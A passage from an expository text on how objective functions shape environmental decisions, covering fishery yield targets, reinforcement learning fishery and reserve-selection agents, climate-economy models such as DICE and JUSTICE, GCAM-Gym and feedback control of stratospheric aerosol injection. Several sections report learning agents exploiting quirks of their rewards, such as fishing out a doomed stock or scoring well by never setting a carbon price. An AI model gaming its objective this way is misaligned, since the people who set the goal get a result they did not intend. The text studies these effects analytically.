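With costs included, even a 40 per cent rate leaves 37,000 tonnes, because the last fish would cost more to catch than they would sell for. Sinn (1982) criticised an earlier model that made extinction look like the natural fate of slow-growing species, a result that came from how the model described harvesting. Extinction is optimal only if the price still exceeds the cost of catching as the stock nears zero. Species that gather in dense shoals, or whose price climbs as they grow rare, may still meet this condition.

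Whether extinction is optimal can also depend on the initial size of the stock. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979) modeled benefits that don't rise in proportion to the catch. They found that when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal only if the stock is already small.

Every row of the table assumes the same fish stock and a correct calculation. What happens to the stock depends on whether the objective includes costs and how heavily it discounts later catches.

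### How MSY became policy

Maximum sustainable yield (MSY) became policy before it had a theoretical basis. In 1949 W. M. Chapman published a bell-shaped curve of sustainable catch against fishing intensity in a magazine of the US State Department. Pauly and Froese (2020) point out in *MSY needs no epitaph* that nothing in biology justified the shape. The curve was still useful to the United States, because the tuna that its fleet wanted to catch off Central and South America fell on the left side, under "inadequate" fishing, while the Alaskan salmon that Japan wanted fell on the right, under "excessive" fishing.

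*Maximum sustained yield* (Finley and Oreskes, 2013) describes maximum sustained yield (MSY) as a tool of Cold War foreign policy. The State Department feared that countries allowed to restrict fishing in their waters might then restrict passage through them. A rule that permitted fishing up to a scientific maximum helped keep those waters open. *A Historical Analysis of the Collapse of Pacific Groundfish* (Oreskes and Finley, 2007) recounts that the biologist M. B. Schaefer supplied the logistic model in 1954 and that an international conference adopted MSY as the goal of fisheries management in 1955. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also included MSY.

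By then, *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (Larkin, 1977) had already criticised maximum sustained yield for setting catches too high and not settling how to share them out. The target also treats each stock separately. Suppose one net catches two species, with maximum growth rates of 40 and 10 per cent a year. The first yields most when boats take 20 per cent of it a year, and the second when they take 5 per cent. Fishing both at 20 per cent eventually wipes out the second, because it can grow by at most 10 per cent.

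Pauly and Froese accept that nobody can take the maximum from every species at once, because some species eat others. They defend MSY as a limit instead of a target. A manager who aims exactly at the MSY stock will end up below it about half the time. They would aim for around 60 per cent of the unfished stock, and more for the small fish that seabirds and larger predators eat. In the logistic model, a stock of 60,000 tonnes still yields 96 per cent of the maximum yearly catch, and boats need to take only 16 per cent of the stock to get it.

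They are more critical of the models that managers use to calculate the target. A later version of Schaefer's model has an extra parameter that moves the peak of the curve. With one setting, the "maximum" occurs when fishing has removed 88 per cent of the stock. Pauly and Froese argue that some agencies adopted targets of 30 to 40 per cent of carrying capacity this way, which made depleted stocks look healthy. Managers of orange roughy, a deep-sea fish, used such a target and also added together separate populations on different seamounts, and many of those populations collapsed. In these cases, managers kept the same stated objective but changed the model they used to calculate the target.

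In 1976, US law instead called for an "optimum yield" that reflects social and economic goals. McEvoy calls this standard slippery and ill-defined compared with maximum sustainable yield (MSY). Optimum yield comes closer to what people want from a fishery, but nobody can compute it until someone specifies how to weigh jobs and seabirds against the size of the catch.

Maximum sustainable yield (MSY) remains in wide use, and Tsikliras and Froese (2019) report that the vast majority of regional management bodies have adopted it. Many US quotas start from the highest fishing rate that a model estimates a stock can sustain, then leave a margin, for example by fishing at 80 per cent of that rate. *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission proposed 2027 limits for 11 Atlantic stocks,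 six of them in line with MSY. The proposal cuts the limit for Bay of Biscay sole by 15 per cent after several years of decline.

Adopting the standard hasn't ended overfishing. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, reports that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization now classes 62.4 per cent of stocks as biologically sustainable, down from 64.5 per cent two years earlier (MSC, 2026). The new count uses a different method and covers more stocks, so part of the fall may not be real.

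### Fishery managers that learn

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can handle fish populations too complicated for a formula, but it still needs a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) starts with a case where the best possible rule is already known to be constant escapement. Each year the agent observes a simulated stock and sets a quota, and its reward is the catch, discounted over time.

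The agent was never given the equation behind the simulator, but its total reward over 100 runs was indistinguishable from that of the best rule. It left slightly more fish in the water than it should have, mostly when the stock was large, because it had rarely encountered large stocks in training. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues then gave the agent the history of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. The agent would have set much lower quotas than the real ones and eventually closed the fishery, though nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

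The reward in this experiment counts only catch. The agent leaves fish in the stock because they produce later catches, so how many it leaves depends on the discount factor γ. With a growth rate of 0.4 and a γ of 0.7, an agent that learned the optimal policy would fish the stock out.

Montealegre-Mora and Lapeyrolerie's team gave their agent a direct reason to conserve fish. Their most complex simulations contain two competing fished species and a predator that eats both. The agent's reward is the weight of fish it catches over up to 200 years. If any species drops below 0.05, on a scale where unfished populations range from 0.5 to 1, the run ends and the agent loses 100/t points, where t is the year the run ends.

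With one species, the agent learned the constant escapement rule. With three species and one fishery, all the rules did about equally well. With two fisheries, the agent beat both standard rules on catch and on avoiding near-extinctions. It kept its lead when one species' growth rate slowly declined, as it might in a warming sea. The agent had learned to fish less when the predator became scarce, which neither standard rule can do. Constant mortality could also avoid most collapses, but only with lighter fishing and a considerably smaller catch. These results assume that the manager knows the exact size of every population, which no real manager does.

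Oddly, the penalty for a collapse shrinks over time, from 10 points in year 10 to half a point in year 200. Half a point is roughly the most that the two fisheries could yield in a single year. After an early collapse, the agent also loses all its later catches, but near the end of a run it has few left to lose. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues noticed a related flaw in the single-species agent, which sometimes fished hard when the stock was already very low. They suspect it learned this early in training. If a collapse is coming anyway, the agent earns more by catching the last fish first. Later in training it hardly ever met such low stocks, so it had little chance to unlearn the habit.

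Lapeyrolerie and colleagues found another case of an agent giving up. They simulated an ecosystem drifting towards a tipping point, beyond which it falls abruptly into a poor state. The reward was a benefit proportional to the ecosystem's condition, minus a cost that rose with the square of the conservation effort. A standard policy of exactly offsetting each year's decline left the ecosystem close to the tipping point, and random shocks pushed it past that point in most runs. The agent put in more effort at first, moved the ecosystem further from the tipping point and had earned more reward than the standard policy after about 200 steps. But in 3 runs out of 100 the ecosystem decayed so far that the agent stopped trying to rescue it. That may well have been the right decision under the reward it was given, so people who think a ruined wetland should be rescued almost regardless of the effort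 required would need to write a different reward.

The most direct comparison of objectives uses walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch in about 30 specially licensed lakes in Alberta. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, simulated a population with 20 age groups. In about one year in 40, it produces 10 to 30 times the usual number of young. They optimised fishing rules for three objectives:

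- The first counts the total weight caught.
- The second raises each year's catch to the power 0.6, which favours steady catches. Two catches of 1 score 2 in total, while a catch of 2 followed by nothing scores about 1.5.
- The third counts only fish more than ten years old, as trophy anglers might.

The table gives the average score of each rule over 500 simulations of 1,000 years. Scores are comparable only within a column.

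| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share every year | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| The same kind of rule, optimised | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Learned, observes stock size | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Learned, observes stock size and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

When the objective was total catch, very different ways of fishing scored nearly the same, so a manager could choose among them on other grounds and lose little catch. When it was steady catches, the optimised rules came close to harvesting a constant share of about 13 per cent a year. Under the trophy objective, the agent that could observe average weight stopped fishing after a large generation hatched, waited roughly 8 to 15 years for it to grow, then took as much as three quarters of the vulnerable fish in a year. It scored about 30 per cent higher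 than the next best rule.

Average weight hardly helped with the other two objectives, which surprised Montealegre-Mora and colleagues. A manager therefore has to decide what to maximise before deciding what to measure.

All these agents worked in simulators with one agreed reward. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case in which US government scientists spent nearly a decade monitoring the Tallapoosa River below a hydropower dam and adjusting its flow. Their formal model had only three river states and four possible flow patterns. How to balance fish habitat and recreation remained a central controversy. A learning agent could search far more than four flow patterns, but it couldn't settle that dispute without a weight for each goal.

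### Choosing nature reserves with CAPTAIN

Reserve planners face a similar choice on land. Their most widely used program, Marxan, looks for the cheapest set of reserves that meets fixed targets, such as a tenth of every species' range. It usually plans all the reserves at once. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) presents CAPTAIN, a reinforcement learning program that can add reserves one at a time as conditions change.

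CAPTAIN trains in a simulated landscape where the climate warms and human disturbance spreads. At each step, it surveys the landscape and calculates a few figures for every unit of land, such as the number of species there that no reserve yet protects, the number of rare species, and the unit's price relative to the remaining budget. A neural network turns these figures into a probability for each unit. The program then selects a unit, and if the budget covers the price, disturbance there drops to a low level.

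The reward is the total value of the species that survive. If every species has the same value, maximising the reward minimises extinctions. Planners can instead set values by timber price, or replace the reward with the number of protected cells, regardless of which species live there. The program learns by making small random changes to the network, running a complete simulation with each, and shifting the network towards the changes that produced higher rewards.

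Silvestro and colleagues trained a version for each objective and compared it with reserves placed at random, averaging over 250 simulations.

| Objective | Result for that objective | Result for species |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise species loss | 26% more species protected | The same |
| Minimise loss of economic value | Less value lost | 10.9% fewer species lost |
| Maximise protected area | 27.6% more cells protected | 13.6% more species lost |

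The version with an area target bought the cheapest land and did worse for species than choosing land at random. Governments have repeatedly set area-based conservation targets, and Silvestro and colleagues warn that such targets may encourage them to protect land that nobody wanted to exploit.

The choice of objective mattered far more than the quality of the data. When the species version relied on surveys with the errors typical of volunteer observers, its advantage over random placement fell from 26 to 24.9 per cent. With a single perfect survey at the start, the advantage fell to 20 per cent.

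The species version chose units whose species complemented each other, rather than those with the most species, since the richest units may all contain the same ones. In one run, its ten reserves contained 447 species, but only 421 species survived in the whole landscape, because a reserve doesn't stop the climate from warming. Counting the species inside reserves would therefore have overstated the success. The survival reward is also a proxy, since a species reduced to a few individuals scores as much as a thriving one.

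CAPTAIN also did better than Marxan in 77 per cent of simulations when both programs added one reserve at a time, and it lost 18.5 per cent fewer species on average. Silvestro and colleagues then tested both on real maps of 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar, with a budget to protect at most a tenth of the land. CAPTAIN protected at least 10 per cent of every species' range in 68 per cent of its runs, while Marxan did so in at most 2 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours CAPTAIN, because Marxan normally minimises the cost of meeting a target and here had a fixed budget. The Madagascar test also measured only how much of each range the reserves covered, not whether the trees survived.

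### Where to restore land

Restoration planners decide which farmland and pasture to return to nature. A hypothetical choice between four kinds of land, with figures per hectare, shows why this is difficult.

| Land | Biodiversity | Carbon | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain scrub | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Drained peat | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Cleared rainforest | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Dry pasture | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If a government has promised to restore 100 hectares, a system that maximises biodiversity will choose the scrub and give up most of the possible carbon, while one that maximises carbon will choose the peat and give up most of the possible biodiversity. A system that minimises cost will choose the pasture, which meets the promise but achieves little else. A system that maximises the sum of biodiversity and carbon will choose the rainforest, which reaches 90 per cent of the best biodiversity score and 80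 per cent of the best carbon score but costs the most.

With a fixed area, maximizing benefit per unit of cost selects the pasture again. If the government has instead set aside a budget of 600, the pasture may be a good choice, because the money would restore 600 hectares of it. That would beat the rainforest on both benefits if the last hectare of pasture helped as many new species as the first, but CAPTAIN's choices suggest that it probably wouldn't.

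Strassburg and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to the whole world in *Global priority areas for ecosystem restoration* (2020). Their program scored natural land that had been converted to farming and grazing on biodiversity, carbon and cost, then searched for the best places to restore under different combinations of the three. They estimated that restoring 15 per cent of converted land in the priority areas could avoid 60 per cent of expected extinctions and absorb 299 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Choosing locations using all three criteria could raise cost-effectiveness up to 13-fold. Achieving several benefits together also depended on including several kinds of ecosystem, so a plan limited to forests would have missed some of the best options.

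## Climate policy as a maximisation problem

A fishery owner who discounts future catches leaves fewer fish in the sea, and climate policy involves the same trade-off between present and future on a larger scale. Cutting emissions costs money now, but most of the damage it prevents lies decades or centuries ahead. To compare the two, economists use integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. The most widely used is the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE), which William Nordhaus began developing around 1990. He later won a Nobel prize for this work.

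### What DICE maximises

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the 2023 version of the model. Its objective function gives the whole future of the world economy a single number:

W = the sum, over all periods, of L(t) × U(c(t)) × Π(t)

Here c(t) is average consumption per person in the five-year period t, L(t) is the population, and Π(t) is the discount factor for that period. U turns consumption into utility:

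U(c) = c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

The parameter η (eta) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. To someone twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of c.)

Economists call a formula like W a social welfare function. W fixes several choices that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. Everyone alive in a period counts equally, so a generation of 10 billion people counts 25 per cent more than a generation of 8 billion with the same consumption per person and discount factor. The optimiser can't raise the score by adding people, because the population figures come from UN projections.

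But c(t) is a world average, so inequality within a generation doesn't affect W. If one person consumes $10,000 a year and another $90,000, then with η = 1 their total utility is the same as if each consumed $30,000. DICE calculates it as if each consumed $50,000.

The climate affects W only through economic output. Warming destroys a share of output that rises with the square of the temperature increase, from 3.1 per cent at 3 °C above the pre-industrial level to 7.0 per cent at 4.5 °C. Cutting emissions also uses output. Eliminating them would have cost 11 per cent of output in 2020, and Barrage and Nordhaus assume that this will fall to 2.7 per cent by 2100. People consume or save the rest.

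For each period, the optimiser chooses a savings rate and the share of emissions to cut. It does so with perfect foresight, as *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* points out, so it has exact figures for future damage and the future cost of cutting emissions. According to *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, the cost of cutting one more tonne on the best path always equals the damage that tonne would do.

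The damage figure of 3.1 per cent is the sum of 1.6 percentage points from published studies, 1.0 from a study of climate tipping points, and 0.5 that Barrage and Nordhaus added to allow for whatever is missing. The published studies generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest, so these affect the recommended policy mainly through the 0.5-point allowance, which nobody has measured. DICE also contains only one kind of good, so enough extra production of other things, such as cars, can make up for the loss of any coral reef.

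Adding something to the objective means putting a price on it. *The mortality cost of carbon* extends DICE to include deaths caused by changes in temperature. Finding the best emissions path required converting those deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption, though estimating how many deaths extra emissions cause requires no such conversion.

### The Ramsey rule and the Stern-Nordhaus dispute

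There are two reasons for a dollar to count for less in the future. The first is pure time preference, ρ (rho), the yearly rate at which utility loses weight simply because it comes later. The second is that people may be richer by then and gain less from an extra dollar. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, the two combine into the Ramsey rule, which economists named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

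r = ρ + ηg

The result, r, is the discount rate for consumption. In 2006 Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics for the British government set ρ at 0.1 per cent a year and η at 1. Nordhaus's 2007 version of DICE set them at 1.5 per cent and 2. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, Stern's parameters give a discount rate of 0.1 + 1 × 2, or 2.1 per cent, and Nordhaus's give 1.5 + 2 × 2, or 5.5 per cent.

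Suppose that emissions today will cause $1,000 of damage in a century. With continuous discounting, preventing that damage is worth 1,000 × e^(−2.1), or about $122, on Stern's parameters and 1,000 × e^(−5.5), or about $4, on Nordhaus's. The table splits each figure into its two causes.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by this because the damage comes later | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Multiply by this because people are richer | 0.135 | 0.018 |
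| Value today of preventing $1,000 of damage | $122 | $4 |

In this example, η accounts for a factor of 7.4 in the gap between $122 and $4, and time preference accounts for a factor of about 4. The larger disagreement is therefore over how much a dollar matters to people who are 7.4 times as rich as people today, although the dispute is often described as one about whether future generations matter less. Both values also depend on how much richer those people are. With growth of 1 per cent the values are $333 and $30, and with no growth they are $905 and $223.

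Stern argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to give their welfare less weight. His 0.1 per cent a year allows only for the chance that humanity dies out, which comes to nearly 10 per cent over a century. Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match the returns people actually earn on investments. If ordinary investments return 5.5 per cent a year, $4 invested today would grow to about $1,000 in a century, so spending $50 to prevent $1,000 of damage would leave future people with less than investing the $50 would.

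Nordhaus's argument holds if somebody sets the money aside and keeps it invested for the people who suffer the damage, but no institution reliably does this across a century. Market returns also reflect the choices of people alive now, and future generations can't take part.

The two sets of parameters led to different recommendations. With Nordhaus's parameters, warming on the best path in DICE reached about 2.6 °C by 2100 and roughly 3.5 °C by 2200. Stern's review recommended limiting greenhouse gases to a range that implied eventual warming of roughly 2 to 3 °C, though it didn't solve for a best path. When Nordhaus ran DICE with Stern's parameters, warming in 2100 fell to about 1.5 °C and the recommended carbon price for 2015 rose about tenfold. He then kept Stern's ρ but raised η to about 3, and the price fell back almost to its original level. A modeller can therefore give future generations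 nearly equal weight and still recommend a low carbon price.

### DICE-2023 and the surveys of experts

The optimal policy in the 2016 version of DICE led to about 3.5 °C of warming in 2100. In DICE-2023 it leads to 2.6 °C, compared with 3.6 °C if current policies continue. Barrage and Nordhaus also nearly doubled the estimated damage from a given amount of warming, revised the carbon cycle and allowed policy to cut more kinds of greenhouse gas, so discounting doesn't explain the whole difference between the two versions.

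The new discount rate starts at 4.5 per cent. Barrage and Nordhaus add a risk-free return of 2 per cent to half of a 5 per cent risk premium, because they assume that climate investments share about half the risk of the wider economy. The rate then declines because growth is less certain further into the future.

They also ran the model with constant rates and calculated the social cost of carbon, the discounted damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

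| Discount rate | Social cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 5% | $32 |
| 4% | $49 |
| 3% | $87 |
| 2% | $176 |
| 1% | $485 |

Tripling the damage estimates raises the social cost from $50 a tonne under the standard optimal policy to $124, a smaller change than lowering the discount rate from 4 to 2 per cent. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* used a different model and a near-term discount rate of 2 per cent, and estimated $185 a tonne when the US government was using $51. That estimate is close to DICE's $176, which suggests that the choice of discount rate matters more than the choice between these two models.

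The recommended temperature is also less firm than the word "optimal" implies. Limiting warming to 2 °C is worth $12 trillion less than following the best path, or about 0.2 per cent of the $6,659 trillion total. Barrage and Nordhaus describe the objective as flat near its maximum. A fairly small error in the damage estimates could outweigh this difference, and the 2 °C limit passes the cost-benefit test if the discount rate is 2 per cent or if damages are tripled.

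Lowering the discount rate raises emissions in the early years, a side effect few advocates of a low rate would have in mind. The optimiser chooses savings as well as emissions cuts, and with a lower rate it saves more, so the economy produces more and emits more.

Surveys of experts have moved the debate towards Stern's end of the range. In 2018 Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 economists, whose median recommended discount rate was 2 per cent. More than three quarters found that rate acceptable. Most didn't derive their recommendation from the simple Ramsey rule. In 2020 Martin Hänsel and colleagues put the experts' values for ρ and η into an updated DICE. With about three quarters of the experts' values, the optimal path was consistent with the 2 °C target, and with about a third it was consistent with 1.5 °C. This study, too, had revised the climate equations and the damages,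 so the results weren't due to the surveyed values alone.

A survey can show what experts would accept, but not whether they are right about what people now owe to people in 2126. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which adds an AI sector to DICE-2023, still calls the discount rate one of the most debated parameters in climate policy. It tests three alternatives, including the average rate that philosophers suggested.

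### Twelve regions and two rewards

DICE has a single planner that maximises one number. The JUSTICE model that Biswas and colleagues built has 12 reinforcement learning agents, each representing a region such as India, Africa or the United States. Every year from 2015 to 2300, each agent chooses how much of its emissions to cut and how much of its output to save. All 12 receive the same two rewards, one for the world's economic output minus climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions, and the other for low global temperature.

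Biswas and colleagues trained the agents with 100 different weightings of the two rewards. Over ten training runs, this produced a Pareto front of 22 policies. Among the policies with the least warming, allowing slightly more warming raised output substantially, a trade-off that a single optimum would not show. A compromise policy near the middle of the front did slightly better on both goals than the best path from RICE50+, a regional model related to DICE that maximises one welfare function. But the training method used weighted sums, so it could have missed some compromises, as in the estuary example.

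The compromise policy also spread emissions more evenly across regions than the other policies did. Biswas and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when every region emits the same amount and approaches 1 as inequality grows. The index was higher on average under a policy that favoured the climate, possibly because developing regions had to hold down emissions they needed for growth. It was also higher under a policy that favoured output, probably because rich regions emitted more. Under the RICE50+ policy it rose to around 0.5 by 2100.

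Neither reward measures equity, so the even distribution was a by-product. A different pair of rewards might have produced an uneven one. The front doesn't show the distribution, since two policies with the same world output and temperature are the same point on it, even if one makes Africa do most of the cutting. A planner who cares about the distribution has to calculate it separately for each policy, as Biswas and colleagues did.

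The Gini index of emissions is also a weak proxy for fairness. It weights all regions equally, whatever their population, and does not measure who pays for the cuts or who suffers the damage. Biswas and colleagues say that designing fair policies would require separate equity objectives and smaller regions.

The temperature reward in JUSTICE also has an odd shape. It equals 1 divided by the warming, so it falls by 0.5 as warming rises from 1 to 2 °C, but by only about 0.08 from 3 to 4 °C. As the planet gets hotter, the agents therefore gain less from this reward by preventing another degree, although warming still reduces their reward for output. In DICE, by contrast, each extra degree does more damage than the one before. Under the compromise policy in JUSTICE, warming reaches about 3.5 °C by 2300.

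### Regions with goals of their own

Each government has its own objective. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduces RICE-N, a model in which each region is an agent rewarded for its own consumption. Each agent sets its region's savings, emissions cuts, trade and tariffs, and can negotiate before it acts. A region that cuts emissions pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the cuts to others.

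A 2025 paper with the same title, by Zhang, Williams and colleagues, compares two forms of negotiation against a baseline without any. Regions either bargain in pairs or form a club whose members put higher tariffs on goods from regions that cut emissions less. Both forms reduced warming significantly for a minor loss of production and spread the cost of cutting emissions more evenly. However, the simulator enforces an agreement by removing any action that would break it, which no treaty can do.

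In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) simulate four identical countries that can break their commitments. If all four make the same effort, each scores −21.78. If one reduces its effort, its score improves to −21.69, but the other three fall to −21.87. Agreements with no penalty did little to overcome this incentive. With a moderate penalty, the countries kept every commitment, and peak warming fell from about 1.55 to 1.47 °C. With a high penalty, they avoided ambitious commitments and did worse as a group than with the moderate one. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present this as a test of how agreements work, not as a prediction about real countries.

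*Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) uses a much simpler model and gives some agents opposing goals. When all the agents were rewarded for staying well clear of an environmental and an economic limit, they reached a sustainable state in about 90 per cent of runs after long training. When one of two agents was instead rewarded for adding carbon to the atmosphere, the agents rarely reached that state.

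The shared reward also had a loophole. Reaching the sustainable state ended the run and its rewards, so without discounting, an agent facing a polluting opponent could earn more by holding the opponent off than by reaching that state. Rudd-Jones and colleagues discounted later rewards to correct this behaviour, not to represent what one generation owes another.

### GCAM-Gym

*GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, October 2026) returns to a single planner but uses a much more detailed simulator, GCAM, which models the world's energy, water, land, climate and economic systems together. The paper compares ways of searching for a good climate policy. The planner controls only a global carbon price, which it sets between 0 and 1,000 per tonne in each of seven five-year periods from 2025 to 2060.

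The score for each period is minus the sum of four penalties:

- 0.40 × (T − 1.5)², where T is the temperature in °C, with no penalty at or below 1.5 °C
- 0.30 × 10 × C, where C is a proxy for cost
- 0.15 × G, where G is a Gini index of emissions per person across five regions
- 0.15 × 5 × any rise in the electricity price beyond 5 per cent, so that a 15 per cent rise counts as 0.10

The climate weight is a third larger than the cost weight, but the trade-off between climate and cost also depends on the penalty formulas, so it can't be worked out from the four weights alone. At 2.256 °C the climate penalty is 0.40 × 0.756², or about 0.229. The cost penalty is 3C, so a cost proxy (C) of 0.076 gives the same penalty. At 1.6 °C the climate penalty is only 0.004, and a cost proxy of just over 0.001 matches it.

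The cost proxy is carbon-tax revenue as a share of economic output, and Zhang and colleagues state that it doesn't measure lost welfare. A government can return the revenue to its citizens, so much of it may not be a loss to them. The formula also gives a cost of zero once emissions reach zero, however expensive the reductions were. Like the index in JUSTICE, the equity term concerns emissions, not who bears the costs.

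GCAM-Gym adds up the seven scores without discounting, so later scores count as much as earlier ones. But the run stops in 2060, and any warming after that doesn't affect the total. A carbon price imposes costs within the 35 years, while much of its benefit comes later.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven methods, each with ten random starting points, or seeds. The table gives results for one of three test settings. To score each method, they took the best score from each seed, dropped the highest and lowest quarters, and averaged the rest.

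| Method | Best score | Seeds that found a policy meeting 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary search | −0.708 | 10 of 10 |
| Bayesian search started by a language model | −0.847 | 10 of 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.850 | 0 of 10 |
| Bayesian search | −0.900 | 10 of 10 |
| Random search | −0.918 | 8 of 10 |
| Language model acting step by step | −1.045 | 6 of 10 |
| Three fixed price schedules | −1.229 | 0 of 10 |

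The reinforcement learning policy never set a carbon price. Under this policy, the temperature reached 2.256 °C in 2060, missing the 2 °C target every time. Yet it scored better than Bayesian search, which uses earlier scores to choose the next policy to try. This is because the cost penalty is zero without a carbon price, and the score contains no separate penalty for missing the target. Someone who saw only the scores would therefore prefer the policy with no carbon price.

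This isn't strong evidence that reinforcement learning found a flaw in the objective. Zhang and colleagues trained the policies on a simplified version of GCAM, which may have taught them that a carbon price wasn't worth its cost. A high score is also compatible with meeting the target. The evolutionary search had the best score, and every one of its seeds found a policy that met the 2 °C target, although that policy may not have been the highest-scoring one. The methods also had unequal chances, because the evolutionary, random and two Bayesian searches had 24 attempts per seed, while the reinforcement learning policies had five, and the step-by-step language model and the fixed schedules had three.

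All these results are in doubt, however, because the software that ran the simulator had serious faults. One policy from the Bayesian search ended in 2060 with a recorded temperature of −0.6625 °C and 113.7 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The carbon dioxide level was about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and about 180 at the coldest point of the last ice age.

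Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to a routine that was supposed to check whether the simulator's equations balanced, but also changed the state of the simulation. When they ran the same policy without that routine, the temperature was 1.964 °C and carbon dioxide was 467.5 parts per million. The temperature under the policy without a carbon price changed much less, from 2.256 to 2.291 °C.

They also found that the check measured imbalances on the wrong scale and that some recovery routines skipped validation, so the software could use the previous year's climate figure when the current one was missing. Of the 2,493 runs recorded as successful, 57 contained values outside the software's own declared limits.

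The objective was the same throughout, but wrong predictions changed the scores. At −0.6625 °C the Bayesian policy had no climate penalty in the last period, whereas at 1.964 °C the penalty would have been about 0.086. Some of the impossibly cold results also appeared on the Pareto front, the set of best available combinations of cost and temperature, because a Pareto front does not screen out wrong predictions.

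Correcting the winning scores wouldn't fix the comparison. Early scores determined which policies the evolutionary and Bayesian searches tried next, so with correct temperatures they might have explored different carbon prices. The run without the faulty check was only a diagnostic test, and Zhang and colleagues don't treat its 1.964 °C as a validated result. They warn that new searches on a validated version of the simulator are needed to establish the policy outcomes and the ranking of the methods.

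## Choosing targets for a controlled global temperature

The climate policies described so far limit warming by cutting emissions, whereas stratospheric aerosol injection would cool the planet directly. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where the gas turns into tiny particles that reflect some sunlight back to space. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way. Nobody has deployed the technique on a scale large enough to change the climate, so researchers study it in climate models.

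Many papers on controlling global temperature treat it as a control problem, with a set point like the 20 °C on a thermostat. A set point is a form of objective function, because the controller is designed to minimise the distance between the measured value and the chosen one. Unlike an objective such as profit, it doesn't reward going further once the target is reached, and a planet 1 °C too cold scores as badly as one 1 °C too warm.

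### The feedback loop

Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017), in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, gave a controller three targets. Each is an average of the temperature T over the Earth's surface, weighted according to latitude ψ:

T₀ = average of T

T₁ = average of T × sin ψ

T₂ = average of T × ½(3 sin² ψ − 1)

T₀ is the global mean temperature. The weights in T₁ run from 1 at the North Pole to −1 at the South Pole, so T₁ rises when the north warms more than the south. The weights in T₂ are 1 at both poles and −½ at the equator, so T₂ rises when the poles warm more than the tropics. Half of the Earth's surface lies between 30°N and 30°S. If that half cooled by 1 °C and the other half warmed by 1 °C, T₀ and T₁ would stay the same, but T₂ would rise by 0.375.

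Greenhouse warming raises all three. The controller had to hold them at their 2020 levels until 2099, in a scenario with very high emissions, by changing the amount of sulphur dioxide injected at 30°S, 15°S, 15°N and 30°N. At the end of each simulated year, it:

- measured T₀, T₁ and T₂;
- subtracted the targets to find three errors;
- worked out how much thicker or thinner the haze of particles should be, and where;
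- converted that into an amount for each of the four latitudes for the next year.

The controller started from a forecast that the planet would warm by about 0.06 °C a year without injection. Each unit of optical depth, a measure of the haze's thickness, cools the planet by about 5.3 °C, so the optical depth should rise by about 0.011 a year. To correct T₀, the controller then added 0.028 × (the latest error + the sum of all errors so far) to this planned depth. If the planet was 0.2 °C too warm in the first year and 0.1 °C too warm in the second, the correction would be 0.028 × (0.1 + 0.3), or about 0.011, the same as a year's planned increase. The sum is needed because a correction based only on the latest error would vanish once the temperature reached its target, and the planet would start to warm again.

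The controller kept temperatures close to their targets over the 80 years, with root-mean-square errors of 0.19 °C for T₀, 0.06 °C for T₁ and 0.04 °C for T₂. Without injection, the global mean temperature would have risen by nearly 5 °C. In the last year, the controller injected 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and the average optical depth was 0.52, compared with a peak of about 0.2 after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

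Feedback also corrected for a poor forecast. Ten-year test runs had greatly overestimated how much sulphur dioxide the southern hemisphere would need, because the Southern Ocean takes decades to cool. The controller followed the forecast at first, then injected much less. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (Cavraro, 2024) recommends feedback control for climate policy in general. Integrated assessment models usually calculate a whole plan in advance, so errors in the model carry over into the plan, whereas a controller that keeps measuring can correct for them.

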